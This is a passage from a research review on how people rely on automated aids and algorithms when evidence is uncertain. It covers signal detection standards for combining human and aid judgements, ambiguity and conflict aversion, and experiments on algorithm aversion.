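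Spain and Bliss avoided these problems in one comparison by telling some students that the aid was highly advanced and others that it was obsolete. With clear images, the description made no reliable difference. When the images were poor and the aid's confidence was 50 per cent, students reported a target on about 16 of 24 trials if they believed the aid was advanced and 13 if they believed it was obsolete. The difference at 75 per cent confidence was similar but borderline. The aid's reputation seems to have influenced students more when they could see less for themselves. This is a finding about compliance, although the paper's title calls such answers "trust behaviors".

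### How much reliance would be right

To judge whether people rely on an aid too much or too little, researchers need a standard. Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions based on noisy evidence, provides one. It measures a judge's ability to tell two states of the world apart by a number called *d′* (pronounced "d prime"):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The hit rate is how often the judge reports a signal when there is one, and the false alarm rate is how often the judge reports one when there isn't. The function z converts each rate into a distance along a bell curve, in standard deviations. A d′ of 0 means the judge does no better than guessing. If signals are present half the time and the judge favours neither answer, a judge with a d′ of 1 is right 69 per cent of the time and one with a d′ of 2 is right 84 per cent of the time.

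Now suppose that a human and an aid examine the same case and make independent errors. Each forms an impression of the strength of the evidence, measured in units of their own noise. The best joint decision uses a weighted sum of the two impressions, with each weight proportional to that judge's d′. The resulting sensitivity is

d′(joint) = √(d′(human)² + d′(aid)²)

Sorkin and Dai (1994), in *Signal Detection Analysis of the Ideal Group*, set out this standard for groups, and later researchers applied it to people with automated aids. If the human has a d′ of 1 and the aid a d′ of 2, the weights should be 1 to 2. The weighted signal is then 1 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 5 and the combined noise is √(1² + 2²) = √5, so the joint d′ is 5/√5 = √5, or about 2.24. Equal weights would give 2.12, and following the aid alone would give 2.

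Noise in the evidence can change the best weights in any direction, depending on whose evidence it affects:

| Condition | Human d′ (correct) | Aid d′ (correct) | Best weights, human to aid | Best joint d′ (correct) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear evidence | 1 (69%) | 2 (84%) | 1:2 | 2.24 (87%) |
| Noise halves the human's d′ | 0.5 (60%) | 2 (84%) | 1:4 | 2.06 (85%) |
| Noise halves the aid's d′ | 1 (69%) | 1 (69%) | 1:1 | 1.41 (76%) |
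| Noise halves both | 0.5 (60%) | 1 (69%) | 1:2 | 1.12 (71%) |

When fog comes down, a driver whose car has good radar should rely on the car more. If the fog instead affects the car's cameras as badly as the driver's eyes, the right amount of reliance does not change. The driver is more uncertain in both cases, so uncertainty alone does not determine how much reliance is right.

People who don't adjust how much weight they give an aid when conditions change can do worse than the aid alone. In *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition*, Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2012) discuss pairs of people who combine their judgements by sharing how confident they feel. Their model predicts that a pair will do worse than its better member if the weaker member's sensitivity is less than about 40 per cent of the stronger one's. The same calculation applies to a person who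 weights an aid's judgement equally with their own. In clear conditions, equal weighting gives a d′ of 2.12, compared with 2 for the aid alone. When noise halves only the human's d′, equal weighting gives 1.77, so the person would do better to copy the aid.

These weights are not the same as weights of advice, because they apply to impressions measured in units of each judge's own noise. For numerical estimates with independent, unbiased errors, the best weight of advice is

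(person's error)² / ((person's error)² + (aid's error)²)

where each error is the typical size of that judge's mistakes. If the person is typically off by 20 and the aid by 10, the best weight is 400/500 = 0.8. It rises to 0.94 if only the person's error doubles, and stays at 0.8 if both errors do. The weight of 0.3 in the earlier example might have been sensible or far too low, depending on how accurate the two estimates usually are.

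### How far people fall short

*Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017) compared people with this standard in three experiments. The 113 participants, recruited at an Australian university, judged whether images of random blue and orange dots were mostly blue or mostly orange. One colour had a 52 per cent chance of filling each pixel. Participants did some trials alone and some with an aid that they knew was right 93 per cent of the time.

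Participants were right about 84 per cent of the time alone and about 90 per cent with the aid. They would have done better still by copying the aid every time. If they had combined their own judgement with the aid's advice in the ideal way, they would have been right on about 96 per cent of trials.

That ideal requires the aid to report how strong its evidence is. If the aid gives only a verdict, the best strategy is to demand less evidence for the aid's answer and more for the other. With a 93 per cent reliable aid and equally common colours, a person should overrule the aid only if their own evidence favours the opposite colour by more than about 13 to 1 (0.93/0.07). Participants leaned towards the aid's answer, but much less than this strategy requires. They also did no better in the first experiment, where the aid gave a numerical rating of its evidence, than in the second, where it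 gave only the colour.

Other tasks have produced similar results. *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task* (2024) reports that people made highly inefficient use of an aid that helped them decide whether two faces matched. Tikhomirov, Bartlett and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying inefficient strategies in automation-aided signal detection*, varied the difficulty of a task based on numerical readings and tried to identify the strategies people used. The best-fitting account was that people adjusted their standard of evidence too little on some trials, and deferred to the aid or ignored it on others.

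Efficiency, meaning how close people come to ideal performance, is hard to interpret. *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection* (2021) reports that people came close to the ideal when the aid was little better than chance, and fell well short when it was highly reliable. But high efficiency is easy to reach with a nearly useless aid, because the ideal response is to ignore it. The 2018 thesis makes the same point about its own 60 per cent reliable aid. People still made better decisions with the more reliable aids, even though they used them less efficiently.

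### One manipulation, several changes

Liang and colleagues avoided part of this difficulty by fixing the aid's accuracy at 70 per cent on both easy and hard trials and telling participants so. Without help, people were right about 95 per cent of the time on the easy dot patterns and 52 per cent on the hard ones, so it made sense to ignore the aid on easy trials and follow it on hard ones. The 162 participants in the second experiment asked for advice on about 8 per cent of easy trials and 30 to 40 per cent of hard ones. Those who had practised on hard patterns were at the upper end of that range.

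Uncertainty raised reliance here, contrary to the usual expectation, but by much less than it should have. This result is about people's use of the aid rather than their trust in it. It also doesn't isolate the effect of uncertainty, because the noise changed the aid from 25 percentage points worse than the participant to 18 points better. People may have asked for advice because they felt unsure, or because they had worked out that the aid was now the better judge.

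In a more realistic task, noise would often reduce the aid's accuracy as well as the person's. A faint medical image may be hard for both a radiologist and the software, and if people followed the software less on such images, it might be because they had noticed it making more mistakes. Experiments that change the aid's reliability directly can leave the person's own evidence untouched, so they show how people respond to a better or worse aid rather than to a harder decision.

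A wider spread of outcomes also makes an aid's advantage much harder for people to notice, even though the aid deserves as much reliance as before. If demand also varies unpredictably by about 50, the person whose estimates are typically off by 20 will miss the actual result by about 54, and the aid whose estimates are off by 10 will miss it by about 51. The best weight of advice is still 0.8, because the extra error is the same whatever anyone forecasts. But the aid's errors, which were half the size of the person's, are now only about 5 per cent smaller.

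To isolate the effect of uncertainty, an experimenter could weaken both judges in proportion, as in the last row of the table. The ideal weights would not change, so any change in the weights people used would have some other cause. The test would still be flawed, because using the aid well raises accuracy by 18 percentage points in clear conditions (from 69 to 87) but by only 11 in noisy ones (from 60 to 71). Someone who finds it an effort to consult the aid could reasonably do so less often in noisy conditions. Many manipulations of uncertainty therefore change the person's accuracy, the aid's accuracy and the gain from following the aid together, and a reported effect on reliance is hard to interpret without all three figures.

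### What the meta-analyses could combine

*A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Trust in Automation* (Schaefer and colleagues, 2016) pooled 164 comparisons from 30 studies and 63 correlations from 16 studies to estimate the average effects of different factors on trust. It grouped the factors into those related to the person, the automation and the environment. Uncertainty in the situation would fall largely under the environment, but there were too few results on environmental factors to estimate how much they mattered.

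Later work has only partly filled the gap. Kaplan and colleagues (2023), in *Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, drew on 65 articles and found that the context people share with an AI system, including the task, predicts trust. But context is a broad category, so this finding doesn't isolate the effect of uncertainty. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of Key Influencing Factors and Their Effects on User Trust*, studied AI assistants in industries such as retail and finance and were interested in why customers adopt them. *How Does the Anthropomorphism of Automated Vehicles Shape Human Trust?* pools studies of features such as human-like voices, which are properties of the machine rather than the situation.

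Results on the relationship between trust and use are also hard to pool, as Patton's review shows. Patton found only six suitable articles that varied an aid's reliability and four that varied workload, and dropped one of the workload articles because its manipulation had not worked. Most of the articles did not report averages for both trust and use, so Patton could describe only the direction of the changes, and even the direction differed among the workload studies.

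Researchers would need to run more studies and sort them by how uncertainty affected the accuracy of the person and of the aid. Otherwise, they might average experiments like Liang's, where people should have relied on the aid more, with experiments where the aid had become worse and people should have relied on it less. The average change in reliance could then be near zero even if people had responded sensibly in every experiment.

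## Ambiguous information and conflicting sources

People need to know how accurate an aid is to judge how much weight to give it, and real users often don't know. A driver in fog may not know whether the car's distance estimates are usually good to within 5 metres or 30. The car's camera and radar may also give conflicting readings, leaving the driver unsure which is wrong. Economists and psychologists have studied how people react to both problems, though mostly with gambles and human experts rather than machines.

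### Ellsberg's urns

In 1961 the economist Daniel Ellsberg described a choice between two urns, each containing 100 red or black balls. One urn has 50 of each colour, and the other has red and black balls in an unknown proportion. A player draws one ball from either urn and wins a prize if it is the right colour.

Most people do not mind which colour they bet on, but they want to draw from the 50:50 urn. They prefer it when red wins the prize, and they still prefer it when black does. No single belief about the unknown urn can justify both choices. Let p be the probability that a ball from that urn is red. Someone who avoids the urn when betting on red must think that

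p < 1/2

and someone who avoids it when betting on black must think that

1 − p < 1/2, which means p > 1/2.

So these players must be avoiding the unknown urn because they don't know its probabilities, not because they have a hunch that it is short of one colour. Economists call this preference *ambiguity aversion*.

In one common model of this preference, people judge each option by the worst probability they consider possible. A player who thinks the unknown urn might hold as few as 30 balls of either colour treats a bet on either colour as a 30 per cent chance, compared with 50 per cent for the known urn. When the chance of winning is very small, however, people sometimes prefer the ambiguous bet.

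### Is a machine like the unknown urn?

Holstein, Böcking and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing the Unknown*, reason that ambiguity aversion leads people to favour their own judgement, "with its familiar uncertainty", over advice from an AI, which would correspond to the unknown urn.

The 50:50 urn has known odds, but people rarely know how often their own judgement is right. Suppose the driver in fog has to decide whether the gap ahead is long enough to stop in. The driver thinks the car gets this right between 60 and 90 per cent of the time, and their own eyes between 50 and 80 per cent. The two options are equally ambiguous. A driver who goes by the worst case compares 60 with 50 and relies on the car's judgement.

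A driver who is less sure how good the car is might put its accuracy between 50 and 95 per cent and their own between 60 and 70. Going by the worst case, this driver would trust their own eyes over the car (60 against 50), even though the midpoint of the car's range is higher (72.5 against 65). Ambiguity aversion therefore counts against the machine only if the machine's accuracy seems more ambiguous than the driver's own.

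Which one seems more ambiguous depends on what the person knows. In 1995 the psychologists Craig Fox and Amos Tversky reported asking Stanford graduate students how much they would pay for bets on next week's temperature in San Francisco and Istanbul. The students offered more for the San Francisco bets, both when warm weather won and when cool weather did, which is the same pattern as with the urns. An experienced sonar officer's mental arithmetic may feel like San Francisco to that officer and like Istanbul to a novice. If so, ambiguity would push experts away from the computer and novices towards it. (Doubt about one's own judgement has a literature of its own, which comes up later.)

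Fox and Tversky also found that ambiguity aversion shrank or disappeared when people judged an ambiguous bet without a clearer one beside it. A driver who leaves the automation on without thinking about the alternative may not show this aversion. These experiments measured what people would pay for a gamble, not how much they trusted or relied on an adviser.

### Smithson's case for separating the unknowns

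Michael Smithson, a psychologist at the Australian National University, argued in a 2018 book chapter that most work on trust treats uncertainty as a single thing that people want to get rid of. He sees trust as an exchange of one uncertainty for another. Someone who hands a task to a machine and stops watching becomes surer that the task will get done but less sure how the machine will do it. People will accept that exchange if they find the new uncertainty easier to live with, so the kind of uncertainty matters.

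With ordinary probabilities, people exaggerate small risks but hardly distinguish one small risk from another. Smithson expects that cutting a machine's failure rate from one in 10,000 to one in 100,000 would raise trust only slightly, while cutting it from one in 100,000 to zero would raise it a lot. Yet the first improvement prevents nine failures in every 100,000 uses and the second prevents only one.

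People also tend to start by assigning equal probability to each outcome they have in mind, and then adjust. If a screen lists "works" and "fails", a user would start from a one in two chance of failure. If it lists three ways of working and one of failing, the starting point would be one in four. Two users of the same machine might therefore trust it differently if their screens listed different outcomes.

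Sometimes people do not know what could happen, which Smithson calls *sample space ignorance*. The programmers of a complex system, for example, often can't list all the ways it might fail. Smithson cited a study in which people disliked this kind of ignorance, but he knew of no work on how it affects trust. He thought it plausible that users would trust a machine more if they believed its makers knew all its failure modes. He also suggested that unknowns damage trust less if somebody can reduce them, especially if that work has started.

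Most of this is conjecture about machines, based on research into other kinds of decisions. Smithson had more evidence for his distinction between ambiguity and conflict.

### "40 to 60" against 40 and 60

Suppose the car in fog displays separate distance readings from its camera and its radar. Both might read "40 to 60 metres", or the camera's might read 40 metres and the radar's 60. Either way, the driver could conclude that the gap is between 40 and 60 metres, with 50 as the best guess. Smithson predicts that the driver will trust the pair less in the second case, when the readings are definite but different.

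The prediction comes from studies of human sources. Smithson (1999), in *Conflict aversion*, reported three studies in which participants generally preferred two vague sources that agreed over two precise sources that disagreed, even though the messages were equally informative. Participants also found the disagreeing sources less credible.

Zhu, Shou and colleagues (2025), in *Conflictive Uncertainty*, compared vague advice with conflicting advice. In their first experiment, 100 adults imagined four decisions, such as whether to buy a new medicine, with advice from two online bloggers. For half the participants, both bloggers put the chance of a good result at 30 to 70 per cent. For the other half, one blogger put it at 30 per cent and the other at 70 per cent. Participants rated the bloggers' credibility from 0 to 100, and the average was 41 when the bloggers were vague and 24 when they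 disagreed.

The researchers also measured how attractive the uncertain option was by finding the exact probability that people would accept in its place. A person who treated both kinds of advice as a 50 per cent chance would accept 50 per cent for either. On average, people accepted 45 per cent for the vague advice and 38 per cent for the conflicting advice. In a statistical analysis, lower credibility accounted for about a third of this difference, so something else about conflict also made the option less attractive.

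A second experiment, with 195 people, covered only the medicine and identified some sources as doctors or politicians. Conflict lowered credibility whoever the sources were. But two doctors who disagreed scored 51 for credibility, compared with 49 for two vague sources with no stated occupation, so a good reputation could make up for the conflict. Thirty-six per cent of participants found the conflicting sources at least as credible as the vague ones.

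Smithson, Priest and colleagues (2019), in *Ambiguity and Conflict Aversion When Uncertainty Is in the Outcomes*, asked 470 North American adults to play the curator of an art gallery. Pairs of experts had examined collections of 20 artworks for forgeries. Some pairs agreed on every work, some were unsure about several works, and others disagreed about several. The participants said which pair they would hire again:

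| Choice between pairs of experts | Given a summary | Shown each artwork's verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Certain and agreeing, over unsure | 84% | 85% |
| Certain and agreeing, over disagreeing | 82% | 82% |
| Unsure, over disagreeing | 65% | 57% |

Most participants wanted experts who were sure and agreed. The preference for unsure experts over disagreeing ones was much weaker, and weaker still when participants could see the verdicts on individual works. This preference did not grow when the proportion of doubtful works rose from 20 to 40 per cent. Participants guessed that fewer works were genuine when the experts were unsure or disagreed, but there was no clear sign that disagreement lowered their estimates more than uncertainty did. All the choices were hypothetical, and nobody's payment depended on them.

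The 1999 studies also found exceptions. When the outcome was bad, people split about evenly between vague and conflicting sources, and when a bad outcome was very likely, they tended to prefer conflicting ones. This may be because disagreement lets people hope that the more optimistic source is right. Yet they still found the conflicting sources less credible. This matters for warning systems, whose messages are mostly about bad outcomes. If two collision detectors disagreed, a driver might trust them less but keep using them.

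### Does conflict aversion extend to machines?

Smithson presented the extension of conflict aversion to machines as plausible rather than established. Both of the reasons Smithson had suggested for conflict aversion look weaker for machines. One is that disagreement makes people suspect that a source is biased or dishonest. A blogger may be selling the medicine, but few drivers would think a radar had a motive to mislead them. The other is that a person whose sources disagree has to side against at least one of them, which is presumably less uncomfortable when the sources are a camera and a radar.

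The reaction may also be stronger. Smithson reports that people usually assume computer models, like experts, should agree with each other. A user who considers machines objective may see two different answers as proof that one of them is broken.

The second study by Smithson and colleagues comes close to a test. In it, 556 people compared weather-forecasting companies by collecting 12 forecasts from each. Some companies always predicted either rain or sun. Others sometimes said that they had no clear forecast, or that their own models disagreed. When people had to choose, they preferred a company with unclear forecasts to one with disagreeing models at odds of about 4.4 to 1.

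The participants then saw what the weather had been. According to the published list of forecasts and outcomes, the unclear company and the one with disagreeing models had the same record. Participants still judged the unclear company more accurate, at odds of 6.8 to 1. If drivers did the same with a car whose sensors visibly disagreed, they would underestimate its reliability even after watching it perform.

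The preference was much stronger here than in the art gallery, although the disagreement was between models. But the scenario did not explain what the models were, and participants chose a company to buy from rather than rating their trust in the models or acting on a forecast. A direct test would give some people two systems that both read "40 to 60" and others one system that reads 40 and another that reads 60, then measure trust and use.

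If people did trust the conflicting systems less, they might be right to. Suppose two sensors err independently, and each one's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 metres. The difference between their readings then has a standard deviation of √(5² + 5²), or about 7 metres. They would disagree by 20 metres or more only about once in 200 readings, so a driver who sees 40 and 60 has good reason to suspect a fault. If the standard deviation of each sensor's errors is 10 metres, a disagreement that large occurs about one time in six and is only weak evidence of a fault. Conflict can therefore help a driver judge reliability in a way that two matching readings of "40 to 60" cannot. Whether a loss of trust is a mistake depends on how often the sources normally disagree.

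Smithson (2015), in *Probability judgments under ambiguity and conflict*, called it an open question whether ambiguity and conflict are distinct kinds of uncertainty.

### Telling people why an AI is unsure

Uncertainty can also be classified by cause. An AI may be unsure because outcomes vary (aleatoric uncertainty) or because it has too little knowledge (epistemic uncertainty). Holstein and colleagues ran two experiments to see whether people rely on advice differently when they know which kind it is. Participants estimated the price of a US home from four facts, such as the number of bedrooms, then saw a price range from a simulated AI and could revise their estimate. The researchers measured reliance by calculating the weight of advice, with the middle of the range as the advice, and did not ask about trust.

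In the first experiment, 40 people learned that the range reflected "data uncertainty" and another 40 that it reflected "knowledge uncertainty", the researchers' plain terms for aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Everyone had to pass a comprehension test. Each person then priced 12 houses, with ranges from 3 to 90 per cent either side of the AI's estimate.

People moved less towards the AI's estimate as its range widened, whichever explanation they had received. The decline was about 50% steeper for epistemic uncertainty, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). The paper's conclusion overstates this result by describing a more pronounced decrease for epistemic uncertainty.

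The second experiment had another 80 participants, with 16 homes each. One group saw only the range, and the other also saw a label for each kind of uncertainty, from "very low" to "very high". The average weight of advice was 0.48 without the labels and 0.45 with them, again not significantly different. In the group with labels, the average fell from 0.88 when both kinds of uncertainty were very low to 0.18 when both were very high. The median when both were very high was zero, so at least half of those responses ignored the advice. The effects of the two kinds of uncertainty did not differ significantly at any level.

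The labels may have had some effect. In an exploratory analysis, people rejected advice outright more often when they saw a label for high aleatoric uncertainty than when they saw only the range, and the result for epistemic uncertainty was borderline. But the same label did not stand for the same amount of uncertainty for both kinds, because the researchers set the four levels separately for each. "Very high" epistemic uncertainty could therefore have widened the range by less than "very high" aleatoric uncertainty did.

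These results probably don't show ambiguity aversion, because the wider ranges also gave worse advice. In the first experiment, the researchers set the middle of each range away from the true price by three-quarters of the stated uncertainty. The middle of a range of 10 per cent either side was therefore off by 7.5 per cent, and the middle of a range of 80 per cent either side was off by 60 per cent. For a person whose own estimates were typically off by 40 per cent, the best weight of advice would have been about 0.97 for the narrower range and 0.31 for the wider one. It was therefore sensible to rely less on the wider ranges, whether or not people disliked ambiguity.

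The weight of advice is also hard to interpret here because people adjusted much less if their first estimate already lay inside the AI's range, and wider ranges contain more first estimates. Some of the fall from 0.88 to 0.18 may therefore come from people who saw no conflict between the AI's answer and their own.

There are arguments for expecting either kind of uncertainty to do more harm. Variation in house prices spoils everyone's estimates, whereas gaps in an AI's training are a weakness of the AI, so a person comparing the AI with themselves should mind the gaps more. Smithson's suggestion about reducible unknowns implies the reverse, because more data can fill the gaps. (Experiments that actually vary the spread of outcomes, rather than describe it, belong to the next section.)

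Asrzad, Tripathi and Li (2026), in *More Than Confidence Scores*, found the pattern that Smithson's suggestion implies. Their 240 participants predicted health insurance costs with help from an AI. Participants relied less on predictions shown with either kind of uncertainty than on those shown without uncertainty information, and aleatoric uncertainty reduced reliance more.

The disagreement with Holstein's first experiment may be partly about definitions. *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* points out that popular definitions of the two terms contradict each other. Holstein and colleagues, for example, count a house's unrecorded features as a source of aleatoric uncertainty, because more examples of the same kind would not reduce it. But someone could reduce the uncertainty by recording those features, which makes it epistemic by the usual definition. People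 who had learned about "data uncertainty" may have thought the AI's makers could fix it.

An earlier abstract, *Layers of Uncertainty* (Asrzad, Tripathi and Li, 2025), appears to describe the same insurance experiment. It describes the main result as a fall in trust, while the 2026 version describes it as a fall in behavioural reliance. The earlier abstract also reports that ratings of perceived trust rose modestly when the AI communicated its uncertainty. If both descriptions are right, participants followed the AI less but said they trusted it slightly more.

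## Why people reject good algorithms when outcomes are unpredictable

In the house-price and insurance experiments, researchers told people how uncertain an AI was. Dietvorst and Bharti (2020) instead made the outcomes themselves harder to predict. Their paper, *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains*, reports nine studies with 4,820 participants. These studies are the strongest experimental evidence that uncertainty reduces reliance on algorithms.

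In the central design, as described by the University of Chicago Booth School of Business, researchers assigned people to forecasting tasks with different amounts of uncertainty and let them choose between their own forecasts and an algorithm's. In an example from the Association for Psychological Science's *A Cloudy Future*, outcomes followed an equation in one task and were random in another. The algorithm always used the best possible strategy, but its chance of a perfect forecast fell as uncertainty rose, as any forecaster's would. People also became more likely to choose their own forecasts as uncertainty rose.

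The choice of whether to use the algorithm is a form of delegation, so it measures reliance. People chose the algorithm less often even when they recognised that it was more accurate on average. A questionnaire about the algorithm's accuracy could therefore have shown high trust while reliance was falling.

The design also avoids a problem in Liang's experiment with moving dots, where noise made it sensible to follow the aid more. Here the algorithm had the smallest expected error at every level of uncertainty, so anyone who wanted to keep errors small on average should always have chosen it.

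### The first unit of error

Dietvorst and Bharti's explanation is *diminishing sensitivity to error*, which means each extra unit of error bothers people less than the one before. The difference between a perfect forecast and one that is off by 2 feels bigger than the difference between forecasts that are off by 10 and 12. People who feel this way will accept some very bad forecasts for a better chance of a nearly perfect one.

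This can favour a worse forecaster. Suppose that how bad an error feels is the square root of its size, so an error of 9 feels like 3 and an error of 25 feels like 5. In an unpredictable task, an algorithm always misses by 9, while a human is exactly right half the time and misses by 25 the other half. In a predictable task, the algorithm always misses by 1, while the human is exactly right half the time and misses by 9 the other half.

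| Task | Forecaster | Errors | Average error | Average felt cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable | Algorithm | always 9 | 9 | 3 |
| Unpredictable | Human | 0 or 25 | 12.5 | 2.5 |
| Predictable | Algorithm | always 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Predictable | Human | 0 or 9 | 4.5 | 1.5 |

The human is less accurate on average in both tasks, but in the unpredictable one the human's errors feel less bad overall than the algorithm's. Someone who chooses by how bad the errors feel would use the algorithm for the predictable task and the human for the unpredictable one.

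More generally, let the felt cost of an error e be e^α, with α between 0 and 1. If the algorithm always misses by a, and the human misses by 0 or x equally often, the human has the lower felt cost when

x^α / 2 < a^α, which means x < 2^(1/α) × a.

With square-root costs, α is 1/2 and the limit is 4a. But the human is worse on average whenever x is more than 2a. People with square-root costs would therefore pick the human, the worse forecaster, whenever the human's bad misses are between two and four times the size of the algorithm's regular miss. That ratio is about 2.8 in the unpredictable task and 9 in the predictable one.

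### What unpredictability changes

Larger errors alone would not produce this switch. If every error in the predictable task became nine times as large, the algorithm would miss by 9 and the human by 0 or 81. The algorithm's errors would feel as bad as 3 and the human's as bad as 4.5, so the algorithm would still come out ahead. The human comes out ahead in the unpredictable task because the human's average error there is only 1.4 times the algorithm's, rather than 4.5 times.

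Real unpredictability does narrow the gap between person and aid. In the earlier example, the person's estimates are typically off by 20 and the aid's by 10. If their errors follow a bell curve and there is no other source of error, the aid comes within 5 of the right answer about 38 per cent of the time and the person about 20 per cent. If outcomes also vary unpredictably by about 50, the figures fall to 7.8 per cent for the aid and 7.4 per cent for the person.

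The aid is still slightly more likely than the person to be nearly perfect, and more likely to be within any other given distance of the truth, so diminishing sensitivity to error gives no reason to prefer the person. People who reject the aid in such a task because they want near-perfect answers must be overestimating their own chances of giving them. This fits the account from Chicago Booth, in which people believed their own forecasts were more likely to be perfect and cared more about that than about average accuracy.

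The belief can be correct when outcomes cluster away from the middle. In an office where many people either never buy lunch or buy it every day, a standard statistical model predicts the average, because that minimises the average squared error, but the prediction isn't exactly right for anyone. Dietvorst (2025), in *Understanding People’s Preferences for Predictions*, gave 251 people imaginary survey results from such an office, where the average was 2.43 lunches in a five-day week. When they predicted the next employee's answer, about 61 per cent gave a number within half a lunch of 0 or 5. People who did better on a short numeracy test were more likely to do this, so they probably weren't misunderstanding averages.

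### An older explanation: seeing the machine err

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) had earlier proposed a different reason why people reject good algorithms. They argued that people lose confidence in a machine faster than in a human who makes the same mistake. They called the tendency to choose a human forecaster over a more accurate algorithm "algorithm aversion".

In their first experiment, 361 people played a university admissions officer and predicted business students' percentile rank in their class. One group made 15 practice forecasts and saw how accurate they were. Another group saw 15 forecasts by a statistical model, a third saw both, and a fourth skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether their pay would depend on their own forecasts or the model's for ten more students.

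Two other experiments asked people to predict how US states ranked by number of departing air passengers. The second, with 1,036 people, directly replicated the first. In another experiment, people predicting student success chose between the model and another participant.

The human forecasts had 15 to 29 per cent more error than the model's in the student task, and 90 to 97 per cent more in the airline task. Yet in all four experiments that varied what people saw, those who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to bet on it than those who had not. This included people who had seen both sets of forecasts, most of whom had seen the model do better.

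Dietvorst and colleagues also asked people how confident they were in the forecasts, which is close to a measure of trust. In the first experiment, people who had seen only the model's forecasts were less confident in it than people who had seen no forecasts (an average of 2.49 out of 5, compared with 3.04), and they also relied on it less. People who had seen their own, larger mistakes were not reliably less confident in themselves.

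None of these experiments varied how unpredictable the outcomes were, but the two tasks differed in predictability. The model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.53 with student success and 0.92 with the airline rankings. Among people who had seen no forecasts, average confidence in the model was 3.04 and 3.30 in the student experiments, and 3.40 and 3.75 in the airline ones. This is a slight hint that people trust algorithms less when outcomes are less predictable, but the student experiments took place in a laboratory and the airline ones online, and the tasks differed in many other ways.

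Later researchers found limits to algorithm aversion. According to *Understanding Algorithm Aversion*, it disappeared when feedback showed that the AI made smaller errors or the human made larger ones. Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, found no sign of it when people evaluated answers to economic questions and were given different information about whether a human or an algorithm had written them. But evaluating a finished answer is quite different from staking money on a series of forecasts.

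### Where the two explanations disagree

Both explanations predict that people will use algorithms less in unpredictable tasks, since an algorithm that cannot be perfect will make mistakes that people can see. They differ when someone knows that a task is largely random but has never seen the algorithm's forecasts. Diminishing sensitivity could already put this person off the algorithm, while the older explanation gives a reason to avoid it only after it has visibly failed.

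The explanations also lead to different predictions when people choose between two algorithms with the same average error, one steady and one erratic. Dietvorst and Bharti found that people preferred the erratic one. In one study, people would pay more to upgrade to a model with better odds of perfection than to others with the same average performance and expected earnings. Intolerance of machine error gives no reason for this preference, and might even lead people to avoid the erratic algorithm because its mistakes are larger. Prejudice against machines cannot explain it either, because people were choosing among algorithms.

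A useful test would reverse the error patterns, so that the human always missed by 9 and the algorithm missed by 0 or 25. People who weigh errors by their square root should then choose the algorithm, while people who simply forgive humans more readily might still choose the human.

The 2015 data also contain evidence against the newer explanation. Dietvorst and colleagues considered whether people choose human forecasts because they think these are more likely to be perfect, and found that people thought the model's forecasts were more likely to be perfect. In the large airline experiment, people who had seen both sets of forecasts expected the model to get about 16 of the 50 states exactly right and themselves to get about 9.

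Among people who thought the model was more likely to be perfect than they were, seeing its forecasts reduced the share who bet on it from 63 to 55 per cent. Beliefs about perfection therefore don't explain why seeing mistakes made people less likely to bet on the model. In the same group, 37 per cent of those who had not seen the model make a mistake still bet on themselves, which neither beliefs about perfection nor seeing mistakes can explain.

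The two explanations may be partly compatible. People who had seen no forecasts expected the model to get about 30 states exactly right, and those who had seen its forecasts expected about 15. The true figure was 6. If people use an algorithm because they hope for perfect answers, seeing it err could put them off by making perfect answers seem less likely. Dietvorst later tried to reconcile the research in *Understanding When Laypeople Adopt Predictive Algorithms* (2025), which also treats expected performance as the main reason people adopt algorithms. It proposes that laypeople judge performance by how often a forecast is nearly perfect, while experts usually look at average error.

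### How much people value being right

The 2025 paper with the lunch example reports 16 studies of people's preferences about errors. In one, people imagined predicting how many of a flower's five petals would have spots, and rated how happy they would be with their performance on a nine-point scale. Their ratings fell by 2.3 points between a perfect prediction and one that was off by 1, and by at most 0.95 for each additional petal of error. The strength of the effect depended on the task. When people rated how someone else would feel about betting on a die, the first step away from a perfect prediction lowered ratings by 5.25 points, and each later step lowered them by at most 0.2.

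People do not care only about perfection, though. Dietvorst gave 504 people a choice between a model that always missed by 1 and another that was perfect on two trials in ten but missed by 4 or 8 on the rest. Ninety-two per cent chose the first model. If a person's dislike of an error of size e is proportional to e^α, they would prefer the second model only if α were below about 0.13, which means caring about little except whether a forecast is exactly right.

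Only one of the 16 studies let people choose between their own forecasts and a model's. In that study, 501 people tried to predict the output of a "number machine" from three input numbers. The machine combined the inputs by a fixed formula and then randomly added or subtracted 1. After 20 practice rounds with feedback, participants chose whether their own forecast or the model's would determine a bonus. The bonus started at a dollar and fell by ten cents for each unit of error.

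For half the participants, the model ignored the random part and was always off by 1. For the other half, the model guessed the random part, so it was exactly right half the time and off by 2 the rest. Both models had an average error of 1, while participants' own forecasts were off by 1.77 on average in practice. Among participants offered the model that was always off by 1, 36 per cent chose it over their own forecasts, compared with 51 per cent of those offered the model that was sometimes exactly right.

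This is good evidence that people prefer a chance of perfection, because both models had the same average error. It does not replicate the central result from 2020, because outcomes were equally unpredictable for both groups. The same researcher also worked on both papers. Much of people's reluctance to use the model remains unexplained, since only 11 of the 501 participants had beaten it in practice, yet nearly half of the participants offered the sometimes-right model turned it down.

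In each of two other studies, about 87 per cent of people chose a model that was usually exactly right over one designed to avoid large errors. This is weaker evidence for diminishing sensitivity than it seems, because the chosen model also had the smaller average error. People who cared equally about every unit of error would have chosen it too.

*Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (2024) offers a rival explanation that does not depend on any special feelings about error. In its mathematical model, a worker wants to appear capable. Following an algorithm suggests that the worker has little to add, so the worker sometimes overrides it even when it is more accurate. Overriding does less harm when the algorithm is uncertain, so the model predicts more overriding as the algorithm's uncertainty grows. This may well apply to doctors or managers whose superiors are judging them, but it does not readily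 explain the number-machine result. The participants in that experiment were online workers with no obvious reputation to protect, and its two models were equally accurate on average.

### Is the preference a mistake?

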